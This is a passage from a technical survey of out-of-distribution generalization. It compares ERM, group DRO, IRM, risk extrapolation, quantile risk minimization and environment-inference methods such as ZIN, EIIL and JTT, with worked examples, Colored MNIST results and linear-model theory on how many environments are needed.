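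Equal risk indicates a stable mechanism only when the unavoidable error is the same in every environment. Colored MNIST meets this condition because a quarter of the labels are flipped in each environment. Krueger and colleagues show in their appendix that equal risks identify the cause of Y when only the noise in X₂ changes between environments, but identify the effect when only the noise in Y changes. Their method did badly on larger versions of the running example in which the noise in Y varied. In one, the average squared error of the weights on the effects of Y was 19.2, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting the variance of Y as a baseline did not solve the problem.

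### What extrapolation costs

The table compares the five predictors from the running example. The first two columns of numbers show risks in the training environments, and the last two show risks in new environments.

| Objective | Predictor | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 0.1 | s = 10, X₂ fixed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.063X₁ + 0.938X₂ | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 8,808 |
| Group DRO | 0.048X₁ + 0.952X₂ | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 9,089 |
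| Risk extrapolation, λ_min = −1 | 0.032X₁ + 0.968X₂ | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 9,385 |
| Equal risks | X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,020 |
| IRM | X₁ | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 |

With X₂ fixed at 100, the group DRO predictor adds 95.2 to every prediction while Y still averages zero. This offset accounts for 95.2², or about 9,070, of the 9,089. The remaining 19 comes from the variation in Y that the predictor no longer tracks.

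IRM's worst training risk is 21 times that of group DRO, but its risk does not depend on X₂. Each step from ERM towards the equal-risk solution makes risk more even across the training environments, but it also puts more weight on X₂, which raises the risk more when an intervention breaks the link between X₂ and Y.

When only the noise level s changes, the group DRO predictor has lower risk than IRM unless s is very small. Its risk is (s + 400)/441, which is lower than IRM's risk of s whenever s is above 0.91. At s = 1,000, far outside the training range, group DRO's risk is 3.2 and IRM's is 1,000. Where IRM's risk is lower, the difference is at most 0.91. These results do not support the claim by Arjovsky and colleagues that robust learning works well for noise levels between those in training, and IRM for all of them. IRM's main advantage is under interventions on X₂.

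### Extrapolation as a repeated game

All these comparisons concern a single worst case. In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) doubt that this is the right measure, for two reasons. First, it makes interpolation and extrapolation look equally hard. The worst mixture is always one of the training environments, and the worst combination with negative weights always gives the minimum weight to every environment but one, so in both cases the learner has only as many candidates to consider as there are training environments. Second, nobody picks future environments in order to harm the model, so a guarantee for the worst of them is often needlessly cautious.

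They instead propose a game of many rounds. In each round, the learner picks a predictor, an adversary picks weights on a fixed set of environments, and the learner's loss is the predictor's risk on the weighted combination. The learner then sees the combination and can adapt. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret falls towards zero.

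When the adversary can pick only mixtures and the losses are strongly convex (they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount), regret grows at least as fast as log T. ERM on all the environments seen so far achieves this rate, so no algorithm can improve on it.

Negative weights make the game much harder because they can turn convex losses into a non-convex one. For example, the losses β² and β⁴ + β²/2 are both convex and lowest at β = 0, but with weights of 2 and −1 they combine to 1.5β² − β⁴, which rises as β moves away from 0 and then falls without limit. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if the adversary can respond to each choice, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero. If the adversary has to fix all its moves in advance, such a guarantee is possible but NP-hard to achieve. They prove this hardness by showing that an efficient learner could also estimate the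 size of the largest set of points in any network with no two directly connected, a problem for which computer scientists do not expect an efficient solution.

Apart from computing time, the difference is moderate. With negative weights, ERM with added noise has regret of order √T, and no algorithm does better. After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, regret per round would be about 0.01 with negative weights and 0.001 for mixtures.

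ERM's optimality in this game concerns how fast a learner recovers from a change, not how high its risk is when the change first occurs. In the running example, a model trained by ERM on s = 10 and s = 20 has a risk of 8,808 when first tested on X₂ = 100. Once that environment is added to the training data, ERM selects about 0.998X₁ + 0.003X₂, and its risk on the next environment of the same kind is 10.1. A high initial risk may be acceptable for a service that can retrain within a day, but not where the first failure is the one that matters. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that a single-round guarantee suits safety-critical uses.

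Their game also leaves out the changes that IRM targets, because the adversary can only reweight environments from a fixed list. Since ERM is optimal in the game but often fails in practice, they suspect that reweighting is a reasonable model of shifts between subpopulations but a poor model of new domains.

### The case for invariance, premise by premise

The argument for accepting a higher training risk has four premises:

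1. Some relation between the features and the answer will stay the same in future environments.
2. The unstable relations differ among the training environments.
3. Training finds a predictor that uses only the stable relation.
4. Future changes are large or frequent enough to repay the lost accuracy.

The premise of a stable relation often does not hold exactly. When disease rates change, for example, so does the probability that a shadow on an X-ray indicates disease. Arjovsky and colleagues reply that the IRM objective varies smoothly with the data, so an approximately invariant relation should give an approximately invariant predictor, whereas methods based on statistical tests may reject the relation outright. This argument addresses small deviations but not large ones, such as a doubling of the disease rate.

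When the relation between the whole input and the label is stable across environments, as when annotators everywhere label images by the same standard, the complete input already satisfies invariant prediction. Krueger and colleagues point out that the condition then excludes nothing, so there is no reason to expect IRM to beat ERM. A student in the dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues likewise gives ERM "great chances of succeeding" on such problems. ERM can still fail there if data or model capacity is insufficient. Invariance can help most when the input mixes stable and unstable relations, as X₁ and X₂ do.

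Invariant learning needs training environments in which the spurious relation varies. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so every relation looks stable across them. Environments that differ only in other respects don't help either. If color agreed with the label for 85% of the images in both training environments of Colored MNIST, color would look like an invariant feature, and the model would fail in the test environment as badly as before.

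Splitting a dataset on some variable can create different environments, but it can also destroy the relation one is looking for. For instance, if the data of the running example are split by whether Y is positive, the average of Y for a given X₁ is no longer X₁ in either half. Arjovsky and colleagues reply that two naturally different environments seem to be enough on many problems, as they were on Colored MNIST. Their theorem for linear models requires a number of environments that grows with the number of inputs, so the hope that two are enough rests on a few experiments.

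The penalties can stop working when a network memorizes its training data. Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST by ERM alone and tracked both the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the risks. With enough training, both fell close to zero. The network had fitted almost every image, so all its training risks were small and nearly equal, even though it still relied on color.

Their remedy is to raise the penalty at about the point where overfitting begins, which gave the best results. A strong penalty at the start pushes the network towards a constant output before it has learned anything useful, and one applied after the network has memorized the training data comes too late. They developed this rule by watching the Colored MNIST runs and say it needs testing on other tasks.

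In the running example, whether Ŷ = X₁ has a lower average risk than the group DRO predictor depends on how common unusual environments are and how they differ from training. Suppose that some future environments are like those in training, with s averaging 15, and that X₂ is stuck at 100 in the rest. The risk of Ŷ = X₁ is on average 14.1 higher than that of the group DRO predictor in the first kind and 9,079 lower in the second. Ŷ = X₁ therefore has the lower average risk overall if more than about one environment in 650 is of the second kind. If the unusual environments have s = 0.1 instead, its risk in them is only 0.81 lower, and they would have to make up more than about 95% of the total.

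In classification, one mistake cannot count 9,000 times as much as another, so large changes have to be more common for an invariant rule to do better on average. On Colored MNIST, the shape rule is 10 points less accurate than the color rule in environments like the training data and 65 points more accurate in environments like the test. It has higher average accuracy if more than about 13% of future environments reverse the colors.

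Defenders of invariance can object that nobody knows these frequencies, which is why a guarantee for all interventions is valuable. But the guarantee requires giving up the same amount of accuracy whether the feared intervention is likely or almost impossible, and someone still has to decide whether it is worth that loss.

### A middle aim: quantiles of risk

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, aim between the average and the worst case, at a predictor that is likely to do well in a new environment. Treat environments as random draws, so that the risk of a predictor varies from one draw to the next. The aim is then to find the predictor with the lowest value of q such that

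P(Rᵉ(f) ≤ q) ≥ α,

where α is a probability chosen in advance. With α = 0.9, the predictor has a risk of at most q in at least 90% of environments, and what happens in the rest doesn't matter.

Suppose that s is between 10 and 20 in 95% of future environments, and that X₂ is stuck at 100 in the other 5%. At α = 0.9, q is below 1 for the group DRO predictor and above 10 for Ŷ = X₁. At α = 0.99, the environments where X₂ is stuck also count, so q is more than 9,000 for group DRO but at most 20 for Ŷ = X₁. Raising α therefore favours Ŷ = X₁, which is less accurate in familiar conditions but much more accurate under the intervention.

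An explicit α is easier to discuss than a penalty weight because it specifies how often failure is acceptable, but it does not account for how bad the failures are. In this example, the average risk would strongly favor Ŷ = X₁, since 5% is far more than one in 650, but the 90% quantile does not reflect this. Estimating a quantile over environments also requires either many environments or an assumption about how risks are distributed, since two training environments alone are not enough to estimate the risk in the worst tenth.

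### Colored MNIST with different groups

Whether a test distribution counts as interpolation depends on how we divide the training data. The test environment of Colored MNIST lies outside the mixtures of the two training environments. Now divide the same training images into four groups by label and color. Because the color depends only on the final label, the images within each group have the same distribution in all three environments, and only the proportions change:

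| Group | Share of training data (%) | Share of test data (%) | Accuracy of color rule (%) | Accuracy of shape rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 0, green | 42.5 | 5 | 100 | 75 |
| Label 1, red | 42.5 | 5 | 100 | 75 |
| Label 0, red | 7.5 | 45 | 0 | 75 |
| Label 1, green | 7.5 | 45 | 0 | 75 |

The test environment is now a mixture of groups that were all present in training, so it falls inside group DRO's set. The color rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, and the shape rule has 75%, the highest possible for any rule based on shape and color. Among red images, for example, any change that raises accuracy for label 1 above 75% lowers it for label 0 by at least as much. Group DRO with these groups should therefore learn the same rule as IRM, if regularization keeps the network from memorizing the two small groups. This prediction comes from the arithmetic, and the experiment by Krueger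 and colleagues does not test it, because their group DRO used the two environments as groups.

The aims are the same here because the group labels identify the spurious feature, color. Someone who can label the images by color already knows that color is the problem and could also have removed it. IRM used only the split of the images into two sources.

### A color that never appeared in training

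Suppose the test digits are blue. No mixture of red and green groups contains a blue digit, so group DRO offers no guarantee. IRM's set of environments includes this one, because painting the digits blue doesn't change the relation between shape and label.

A network trained with IRM may still misread blue digits. If it receives separate red, green and blue channels, the blue one was empty in every training image, so the training data don't constrain the weights attached to it. Many functions depend only on shape for red and green images, and all of them satisfy the invariance condition in training, but they can classify blue images differently. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of inputs it has seen.

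This problem does not arise in the running example, even when X₂ jumps to one million, because the predictor is linear and its coefficient on X₂ is zero, so X₂ has no effect on the prediction at any value. The extrapolation depends on both the invariance condition and the linear form, and a neural network does not have the linear form.

A milder test suggests how hard this is in practice. Krueger and colleagues gave each color in Colored MNIST two shades and varied how unevenly the two training environments used them. In one of the more uneven cases, they tried 340 random settings for each method. The variance penalty beat chance in 2.0% of trials, and IRM in none.

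### A rare group in which a feature means the opposite

In a hypothetical diagnosis task, 5% of patients take a drug that reverses the meaning of a blood marker. The marker gives the right diagnosis for 90% of patients who don't take the drug, but only 10% of those who do. A second marker is right for 70% of patients in both groups. Sick and healthy patients are equally common in each group, and the model receives both markers as input but not whether the patient takes the drug.

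Suppose 5% of patients take the drug at each of hospitals A and B. The strong marker is then right for 86% of patients at each hospital (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Its relation to the disease is the same at both, so IRM's invariance constraint, with hospitals as environments, does not rule it out, and the model misdiagnoses nine out of ten patients on the drug. Group DRO, with patients grouped by drug use and diagnosis, selects the weak marker, which raises accuracy from 10% to 70% for patients on the drug and lowers it from 90% to 70% for everyone else. The two objectives conflict here because the marker that is stable across hospitals fails the rare group.

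If the share of patients on the drug is 5% at hospital A and 15% at hospital B, the strong marker is right for 86% of patients at A and 78% at B. Its relation to the disease now varies between the hospitals, so invariant prediction rejects it, and both methods choose the weak marker. IRM protects the rare group here only because the group's size happens to differ between the hospitals.

The result changes again if drug use is one of the model's inputs. The model can then predict from the strong marker for most patients and reverse that prediction for those on the drug, which gives 90% accuracy in both groups. Group DRO would select this rule. IRM with drug use as the environment could accept it too, but this is worrying because any use of the markers would satisfy the invariance condition. The condition compares the average of Y only at feature values that occur in more than one environment,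 and no value occurs in both if the features include drug use.

The same gap occurs whenever the environment can be identified from the input, as it could from the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied. A representation that retains this information can nearly satisfy invariant prediction while using a different rule at each of two hospitals, and both rules may be wrong at a third.

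## Environment labels: what they supply and what can replace them

IRM requires an environment label for each training example because its penalty compares environments. Without these labels, the training data form a single pooled environment, and the invariance condition requires only that the classifier be optimal on the pooled data. The ERM solution meets this condition and has the lowest risk, so IRM selects it. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) accordingly treats ordinary ERM as training with a single environment.

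In the running example, pooling equal amounts of data from s = 10 and s = 20 leads IRM back to Ŷ = X₁/16 + 15X₂/16, which relies mostly on the effect of Y. Pooling has a similar effect on Colored MNIST, where the derivatives in the IRMv1 penalty for a color-only model are equal and opposite in the two training environments. They cancel on the pooled data, so the penalty is zero, as it would be for an invariant feature.

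### Two explanations for the same data

A better algorithm cannot fully solve this problem. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that pooled inputs and answers do not determine which features are invariant. The proof starts with two processes that produce identical pooled data.

In the first process, which is the one used in Colored MNIST, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while color matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The second process swaps the roles of color and shape, so color matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

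If the two environments are equally large, both processes give the same pooled data:

| Shape matches label | Color matches label | Share of pooled data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75 |
| No | Yes | 21.25 |
| Yes | No | 11.25 |
| No | No | 3.75 |

More data would not distinguish the two processes, because every probability is the same under both. Environment labels make the difference obvious, since only one feature has the same accuracy in both environments.

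Lin and colleagues built image datasets from both processes. In each test environment, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The table shows test accuracy in percent and includes EIIL, a method explained below that infers environments from pooled data.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST | Version with swapped roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
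| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

ERM and EIIL each fail on one of the datasets, and only IRM does well on both without being told which feature to use.

Lin and colleagues' theorem extends the example to any pooled distribution that contains spurious features. Another process produces the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process. A method that sees only inputs and answers can succeed on a particular dataset only if its built-in assumptions about spurious features happen to be right for that dataset.

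### What the two kinds of label cost

Data collection often records environment labels already, such as which hospital treated a patient or where a camera trap was placed. Group labels require someone to suspect that a particular attribute matters and then annotate it. In the pneumothorax study, a radiologist had to notice that the network was missing cases in patients without chest drains before he could label the films for drains. In the CivilComments dataset, annotators had to mark every demographic identity that a comment mentions.

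Qiao and Low also regard group information as usually harder to obtain than environment labels. If two environments contain the same groups in different proportions, environment labels show that the proportions differ, but not which attribute accounts for the difference.

Environment labels can also be missing or hard to choose. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) points out that privacy rules may prevent the use of these labels. Even when an X-ray comes with the identity of the device, the department and the hospital, it may be unclear which of these should define the environments.

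### What makes a partition useful

To get around their impossibility result, Lin and colleagues use additional information Z about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function ρ that uses Z to sort the examples into environments, two by default. It chooses the features Φ and a shared classifier w to minimize

R(w∘Φ) + λ Σ_k [R_k(w∘Φ) − R_k(w_k∘Φ)],

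where R is the risk on all the data, R_k is the contribution of environment k, and w_k is a classifier fitted to that environment alone. The bracket measures how much the environment would gain from having its own classifier. At the same time, the method chooses ρ to make the sum of these gains as large as possible, so that the features have to withstand the most revealing split.

Whether this works depends on two conditions. Let H(Y | X) be the lowest average loss a classifier can reach when predicting Y from X.

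- No split may improve predictions from the invariant features X_v: H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every available ρ.
- For each spurious feature X_s, some split must improve predictions: H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C for some constant C > 0.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient under further assumptions, such as that every feature adds some information about Y. They also prove that both are necessary, because ZIN discards invariant features if the first fails and keeps spurious ones if the second fails. The guarantees cover feature selection and linear combinations of features, but not neural networks in general.

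The pooled Colored MNIST data show how much the choice of split matters. The table gives the reduction in cross-entropy loss (using natural logarithms) when a classifier that uses only shape or only color is also given the part of the split each image belongs to.

| Split | Reduction for shape | Reduction for color |
|---|---|---|
| The two original environments | 0 | 0.010 |
| Random halves | 0 | 0 |
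| By label | 0.562 | 0.423 |
| By whether color matches the label | 0 | 0.423 |
| By whether shape matches the label | 0.562 | 0 |

A good split gives shape a penalty of zero and color a large penalty. Splitting the data randomly in half provides no information about either feature. Splitting by label makes the label constant within each part, so shape is no longer invariant and receives an even larger penalty than color. Splitting by whether color matches the label exposes color about 42 times as strongly as the original environments do. Splitting by whether shape matches the label would instead make a method discard shape and keep color.

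The first condition also limits what Z can be. Lin and colleagues advise against using a direct cause or effect of Y, because it contains information about Y that the invariant features lack. A hospital's identity is unsuitable for the same reason if the disease is more common there and the features do not account for the difference.

Lin and colleagues trained land-cover classifiers on satellite data from outside Africa and tested them on Africa. ERM reached 58.3% accuracy. ZIN reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude as Z, but only 62.5% with climate variables, which themselves help predict land cover. On a CelebA task of recognizing smiles, where smiling correlated with gender in training, ERM and ZIN with one additional attribute both had a worst test accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN reached 67.3% with seven additional attributes, and IRM reached 75.0% with gender as the environment, so the additional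 attributes only partly replaced the gender label.

A learned split can also do better than a manual one. Lin and colleagues trained models on prices of houses built up to 1950 and tested them on newer houses. IRM with one environment per decade had an average squared error of 0.446, compared with 0.334 for ZIN, which used the year of construction as Z.

### Inferring environments from a reference model

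Creager and colleagues try to do without additional information in environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL). The method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually by ERM, and then keep it fixed.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the IRMv1 penalty of the reference model as large as possible.
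3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, with IRM or another method that needs environment labels.

When the model outputs a single score, the second step tends to separate the examples that the reference model gets right from those it gets wrong. Multiplying the scores by slightly more than 1 makes the model more confident, which lowers the loss on correct predictions and raises it on errors. The derivatives in the penalty therefore have opposite signs for the two kinds of example, and would partly cancel if both kinds were in the same environment.

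The inferred environments separate images whose color matches the label from images whose color doesn't. For a model that uses only color and is 85% confident, the average derivative is −0.26 on the first group, which it gets right, and +1.47 on the second, which it gets wrong. In the original environments it was only ±0.087, so IRM penalizes reliance on color much more heavily under the inferred split.

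On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy without environment labels, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original labels and 13.8% for ERM. The difference between EIIL and IRM is about the size of the variation between runs, although Creager and colleagues present it as an improvement. They also changed a set of 48,842 census records so that race and sex predicted income in the training data and the pattern was reversed in the test data. ERM's test accuracy fell to 31.1%, while a method that gives more weight to high-loss examples reached 61.3% and EIIL reached 78.8%.

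On Waterbirds and CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used group DRO instead of IRM in the third step. On Waterbirds, most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land were placed in the same inferred environment, and worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7%. Group DRO with the true group labels reached 84.6%. These experiments show that a model's errors can substitute for group labels, but they do not test invariance.

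Lin and colleagues object that EIIL violates their first condition because it can assign each example to an environment separately. It could therefore split the data by label, for example, and shape would no longer be invariant. The ZIN guarantee therefore doesn't apply to EIIL, but EIIL may still succeed. The result depends on which split the reference model leads to, and Creager and colleagues acknowledge that several splits can violate invariance equally strongly.

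Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM) looks for environments by clustering instead. According to *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023), it fits the clusters with the EM algorithm, which alternates between assigning examples to clusters and updating each cluster's description. HRM also alternates between clustering and invariant learning so that each can improve the other. Lin and colleagues note that HRM relies on spurious features differing more between clusters than causal features do. In their tests, HRM had an error of 0.462 on the house prices, slightly below ERM's 0.476, but it did no better than random guessing on a set of artificial classification tasks.

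### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first model's errors more directly. Their method, JTT, aims at worst-group accuracy and does not infer environments for an invariance penalty:

1. Train a model by ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Make a new training set that contains each of these examples λ times and every other example once.
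4. Train the final model on this set by ERM.

The table compares worst-group test accuracy in percent for EIIL and JTT. The last column shows group DRO, which had group labels for the training data.

| Method | Dataset | ERM | Method's result | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| EIIL | CivilComments | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |
| JTT | Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
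| JTT | CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| JTT | MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| JTT | CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average, but only about half of it on MultiNLI. The table does not show which of the two methods is better, because the ERM baselines differ by 12 points on Waterbirds.

Liu and colleagues then used the group labels to examine the errors. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the errors but only 1.2% of the training data. The other errors included waterbirds on water, another fairly rare group. Removing waterbirds on water from the error set reduced worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every error with a random example from the same group reduced worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered far more than the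 particular images.

JTT does not need group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them in the validation data to choose its settings. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the ERM results in the table. A small labeled set can be enough, as JTT reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with only 119 validation images, but someone must still know which attribute to label.

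### When the first model learns the right feature

EIIL and JTT both need a first model that relies on the spurious feature, because they use its errors to steer the final model away from whatever feature the first one used. Creager and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST by changing the share of flipped labels. With 25% flipped, color is the better predictor in training, and ERM learns it. With 5% flipped, shape is right 95% of the time and color 85%, so ERM learns shape. EIIL then separates the images by whether shape matches the label, and invariant learning on those groups penalizes reliance on shape.

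EIIL matched or exceeded IRM when more than 20% of the labels were flipped. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM, and below 10% it failed while ERM did well. When Creager and colleagues replaced the ERM reference with a model that used only color, EIIL did well at every noise level. This confirms that the reference model caused the failure, but building a color-only reference requires knowing that color is the spurious feature.

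Lin and colleagues' artificial tasks show the same dependence. In one, the invariant feature matched the answer 90% of the time and the spurious feature about 85% on average. EIIL's accuracy in the worst test environment was 16.8%, compared with 57.3% for ERM. In another, the invariant feature matched 80% of the time and the spurious one about 95%, and EIIL reached 59.4%, compared with 7.6% for ERM. ZIN, which used the time of each example as Z, came within about one percentage point of IRM with the true environments in both cases.

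EIIL's failure on the version of Colored MNIST with swapped roles is harder to guard against. Color is still the better predictor, so ERM learns it, but in this version color is also the invariant feature. EIIL discards color and learns shape, which explains its 17.8% test accuracy. Its training accuracy was similar on the two datasets (72.5% and 74.0%), so the failure was not visible during training.

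JTT faces the same ambiguity. Suppose its first model uses only color. Counting each of that model's errors twice lowers the color rule's accuracy on the new training set from 85% to 74%, while the shape rule stays at 75%. At a weight of about 5.7, color carries no information about the label, and at higher weights the second model can gain training accuracy by reversing the color rule. These results are the same for both versions of the dataset, although color is spurious in only one. Validation data with the right group labels could reveal the mistake.

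The length of the first training stage also matters. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse with much shorter or longer training. A model that trains for too long memorizes the rare examples and no longer misclassifies them. Creager and colleagues also got better results on Waterbirds from reference models they had not fully trained. They suspect this is because networks first learn easy features such as background color.

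### Discovered domains in patient records

A recent clinical method uses medical knowledge to define the environments. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, start from the ICD-9 classification of diseases, a tree in which broad categories branch into specific diagnoses. Their method, UdonCare, works as follows:

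1. Score each category by how similar the model's representations of its diagnoses are, how many diagnoses it covers and how specific it is.
2. Use the scores to decide whether to keep a broad category or its subdivisions.
3. Assign each patient to all the remaining categories that contain one of the patient's diagnoses.
4. Compute a vector from these categories, subtract the part of the patient's representation that points in its direction, and predict from the rest.

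The method repeats these steps during training, so the categories can change with the representation. In one run, it merged 15 types of heart failure into a single category but kept several types of acute rheumatic fever separate. This adaptive level of detail gave better diagnosis predictions than cutting the tree at any fixed level.

More detail did not consistently improve accuracy when Hu and colleagues added procedures and medications on a readmission task. The number of categories rose from 438 to 1,097, and the share of patients who had the same domain as at least one other patient fell from 89.4% to 53.8%. If almost every patient has a separate domain, few patients can be compared within each one.

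Using diagnoses to define domains also risks removing information about stable predictors. Heart failure, for example, may raise the chance of readmission at every hospital. Hu and colleagues found little overlap between the directions that predict the outcome and those that predict the domain, which is reassuring but doesn't establish that the removed information is spurious.

Their main tests do not involve new hospitals. They train on patients with public insurance and test on those with private insurance, or train on earlier admissions and test on later ones. A smaller test does use new sites. Hu and colleagues trained on American hospitals in the Northeast, West and South and tested on hospitals in the Midwest. They measured readmission prediction by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the true cases with fewer false alarms. On a scale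 from 0 to 100, the results were:

| Method | Midwest hospitals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the other regions | 12.0 |
| IRM | 15.7 |
| ManyDG, which treats each patient as a separate domain | 17.5 |
| UdonCare | 18.4 |
| Training on Midwest data | 22.7 |

The gain over ordinary training therefore held at unseen sites, but ManyDG already achieved most of it, and UdonCare scored 0.8 points higher. On diagnosis prediction, the share of true diagnoses among the model's top ten guesses was nearly the same for both, at 77.0% and 76.9%. With only one held-out region, the test cannot show how much the advantage would vary across groups of new hospitals.

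## When invariant training recovers the right features and when it fails

IRM can miss the right features even when the environment labels are correct. A feature can look invariant in every training environment but fail in a new one, either because the training environments are too few or too similar, or because the penalty enforces only part of the invariance condition. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely when each of these failures occurs in simple models, but much less is known about neural networks.

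### A guarantee for linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues prove their main positive result, Theorem 9, for data of the form

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε and X = S(Z₁, Z₂).

Z₁ contains the stable features, and ε is zero-mean noise independent of them. Z₂ contains the varying features, which may be correlated with Z₁ and ε in any way. The learner sees only X, which consists of d linear mixtures of Z₁ and Z₂. Some linear map can recover Z₁ from X. In the running example, Z₁ is X₁, Z₂ is X₂ and there is no mixing. The theorem assumes neither Gaussian data nor a causal graph.

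Suppose a linear representation extracts independent features from the inputs, and one classifier on top of it is optimal in every training environment. Then, by the theorem, the same predictor is invariant in every other environment of this form if the training environments are diverse enough.

A short calculation shows why diversity is enough. Let x be the difference between the predictor's weights on the inputs and the weights that produce γ·Z₁. Because the classifier is optimal in environment e, Φ must map the vector

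q_e = E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε]

to zero. The vectors that Φ maps to zero fill a space of only d − r dimensions. If the vectors q_e from the training environments span more dimensions than that, they cannot all fit, so x must be zero and the predictor uses only Z₁. The diversity condition, which Arjovsky and colleagues call linear general position, requires a span of more than d − r dimensions for every nonzero x. It also requires more than d − r + d/r environments.

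With 100 inputs, this means more than 199 environments if Φ keeps one feature, more than 100 if it keeps ten and more than 52 if it keeps 50, so representations that discard less information need fewer environments. The original Colored MNIST experiment used two environments and images with 392 input values. A linear problem with that many inputs would need about 200 environments even if Φ kept half of the dimensions. The theorem doesn't cover the experiment's success in any case, because the networks were not linear and flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise.

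The diversity condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the running example shows. The ideal representation there keeps one of two inputs, so the vectors q_e must span two dimensions for every nonzero x. For the predictor that always outputs 0, x is (−1, 0) and q_e is s × (−1, −2). Changing s changes only the length of q_e, so the vectors span one dimension and the condition fails for any number of noise levels. IRM still finds Ŷ = X₁ from two environments, because the zero predictor has a higher risk. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that violations have measure zero, so randomly drawn covariance matrices would almost never produce one, but environments that differ in a single setting, such as a noise level, are not drawn at random.

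### How many environments are enough?

The theorem does not cover cases with fewer environments, and the IRM objective does not favor a representation with many features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) addresses both gaps with a model of classification. The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. The stable features are Gaussian with mean yμ_c, and the varying features are Gaussian with mean yμ_e, where μ_e depends on the environment. The learner sees unlimited examples, each a function of all these features.

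When that function is linear, the result is a sharp threshold. Let E be the number of training environments and d_e the number of varying features. Under mild conditions that exclude special arrangements of the environments, the best predictor based on the stable features alone is the global minimum of the IRM objective if and only if

E > d_e.

An example with two environments and two varying features shows how invariant training fails at or below the threshold. Let all variances be 1 and both labels equally common, and let μ_e be (1, 0) in one environment and (0, 1) in the other. Each varying feature predicts the label in only one environment, so neither looks invariant on its own. But their sum divided by √2 has mean 0.71y and variance 1 in both environments. The best classifier therefore gives this combination the same weight in both, so the combination satisfies the invariance condition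 exactly.

Now suppose a new environment has μ_e = (−1, −1), which changes the projection's mean to −1.41y. If there is also one stable feature with mean 0.5y and variance 1, the accuracies are:

| Features used | Both training environments (%) | New environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 69 | 69 |
| Projection | 76 | 8 |
| Both | 81 | 19 |

IRM selects the predictor in the last row because it has the lowest risk of those that satisfy the condition. By symmetry, ERM with a linear model selects the same predictor, so IRM's constraint makes no difference here. The second row illustrates another of Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorems, which shows that a predictor that ignores the stable features altogether can satisfy the constraint and have a lower error than the best stable predictor.

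A third environment with μ_e = (1, 1) would solve the problem, because no direction has the same nonzero mean in all three. The third environment would not help if it were at (0.5, 0.5), because that point lies on the line between the first two and the projection's mean there is again 0.71y. In general, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a representation can keep d_e + 1 − E dimensions of the varying features and still satisfy the constraint. With E = 10 environments and d_e = 1,000 varying features, it can keep 991 dimensions.

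### Feature matching with fewer environments

In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) propose a way around the threshold. For a variant of the same model, they prove that neither ERM nor IRM generalizes unless the number of environments grows in proportion to the number of varying features. The number of environments their algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of varying features. It selects features whose distribution within each class is the same across environments, and repeats this with new environments until only stable features remain.

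The saving is possible because a covariance matrix contains far more information than a mean. Requiring equal means in one more environment removes one dimension. But if the difference between two environments' covariance matrices is invertible, a standard result in linear algebra shows that the covariances can match on a subspace with at most half of the dimensions. Each new pair of environments can therefore remove at least half of the remaining varying dimensions. Starting from 1,024 dimensions, ten such halvings leave one, while IRM would need 1,025 environments.

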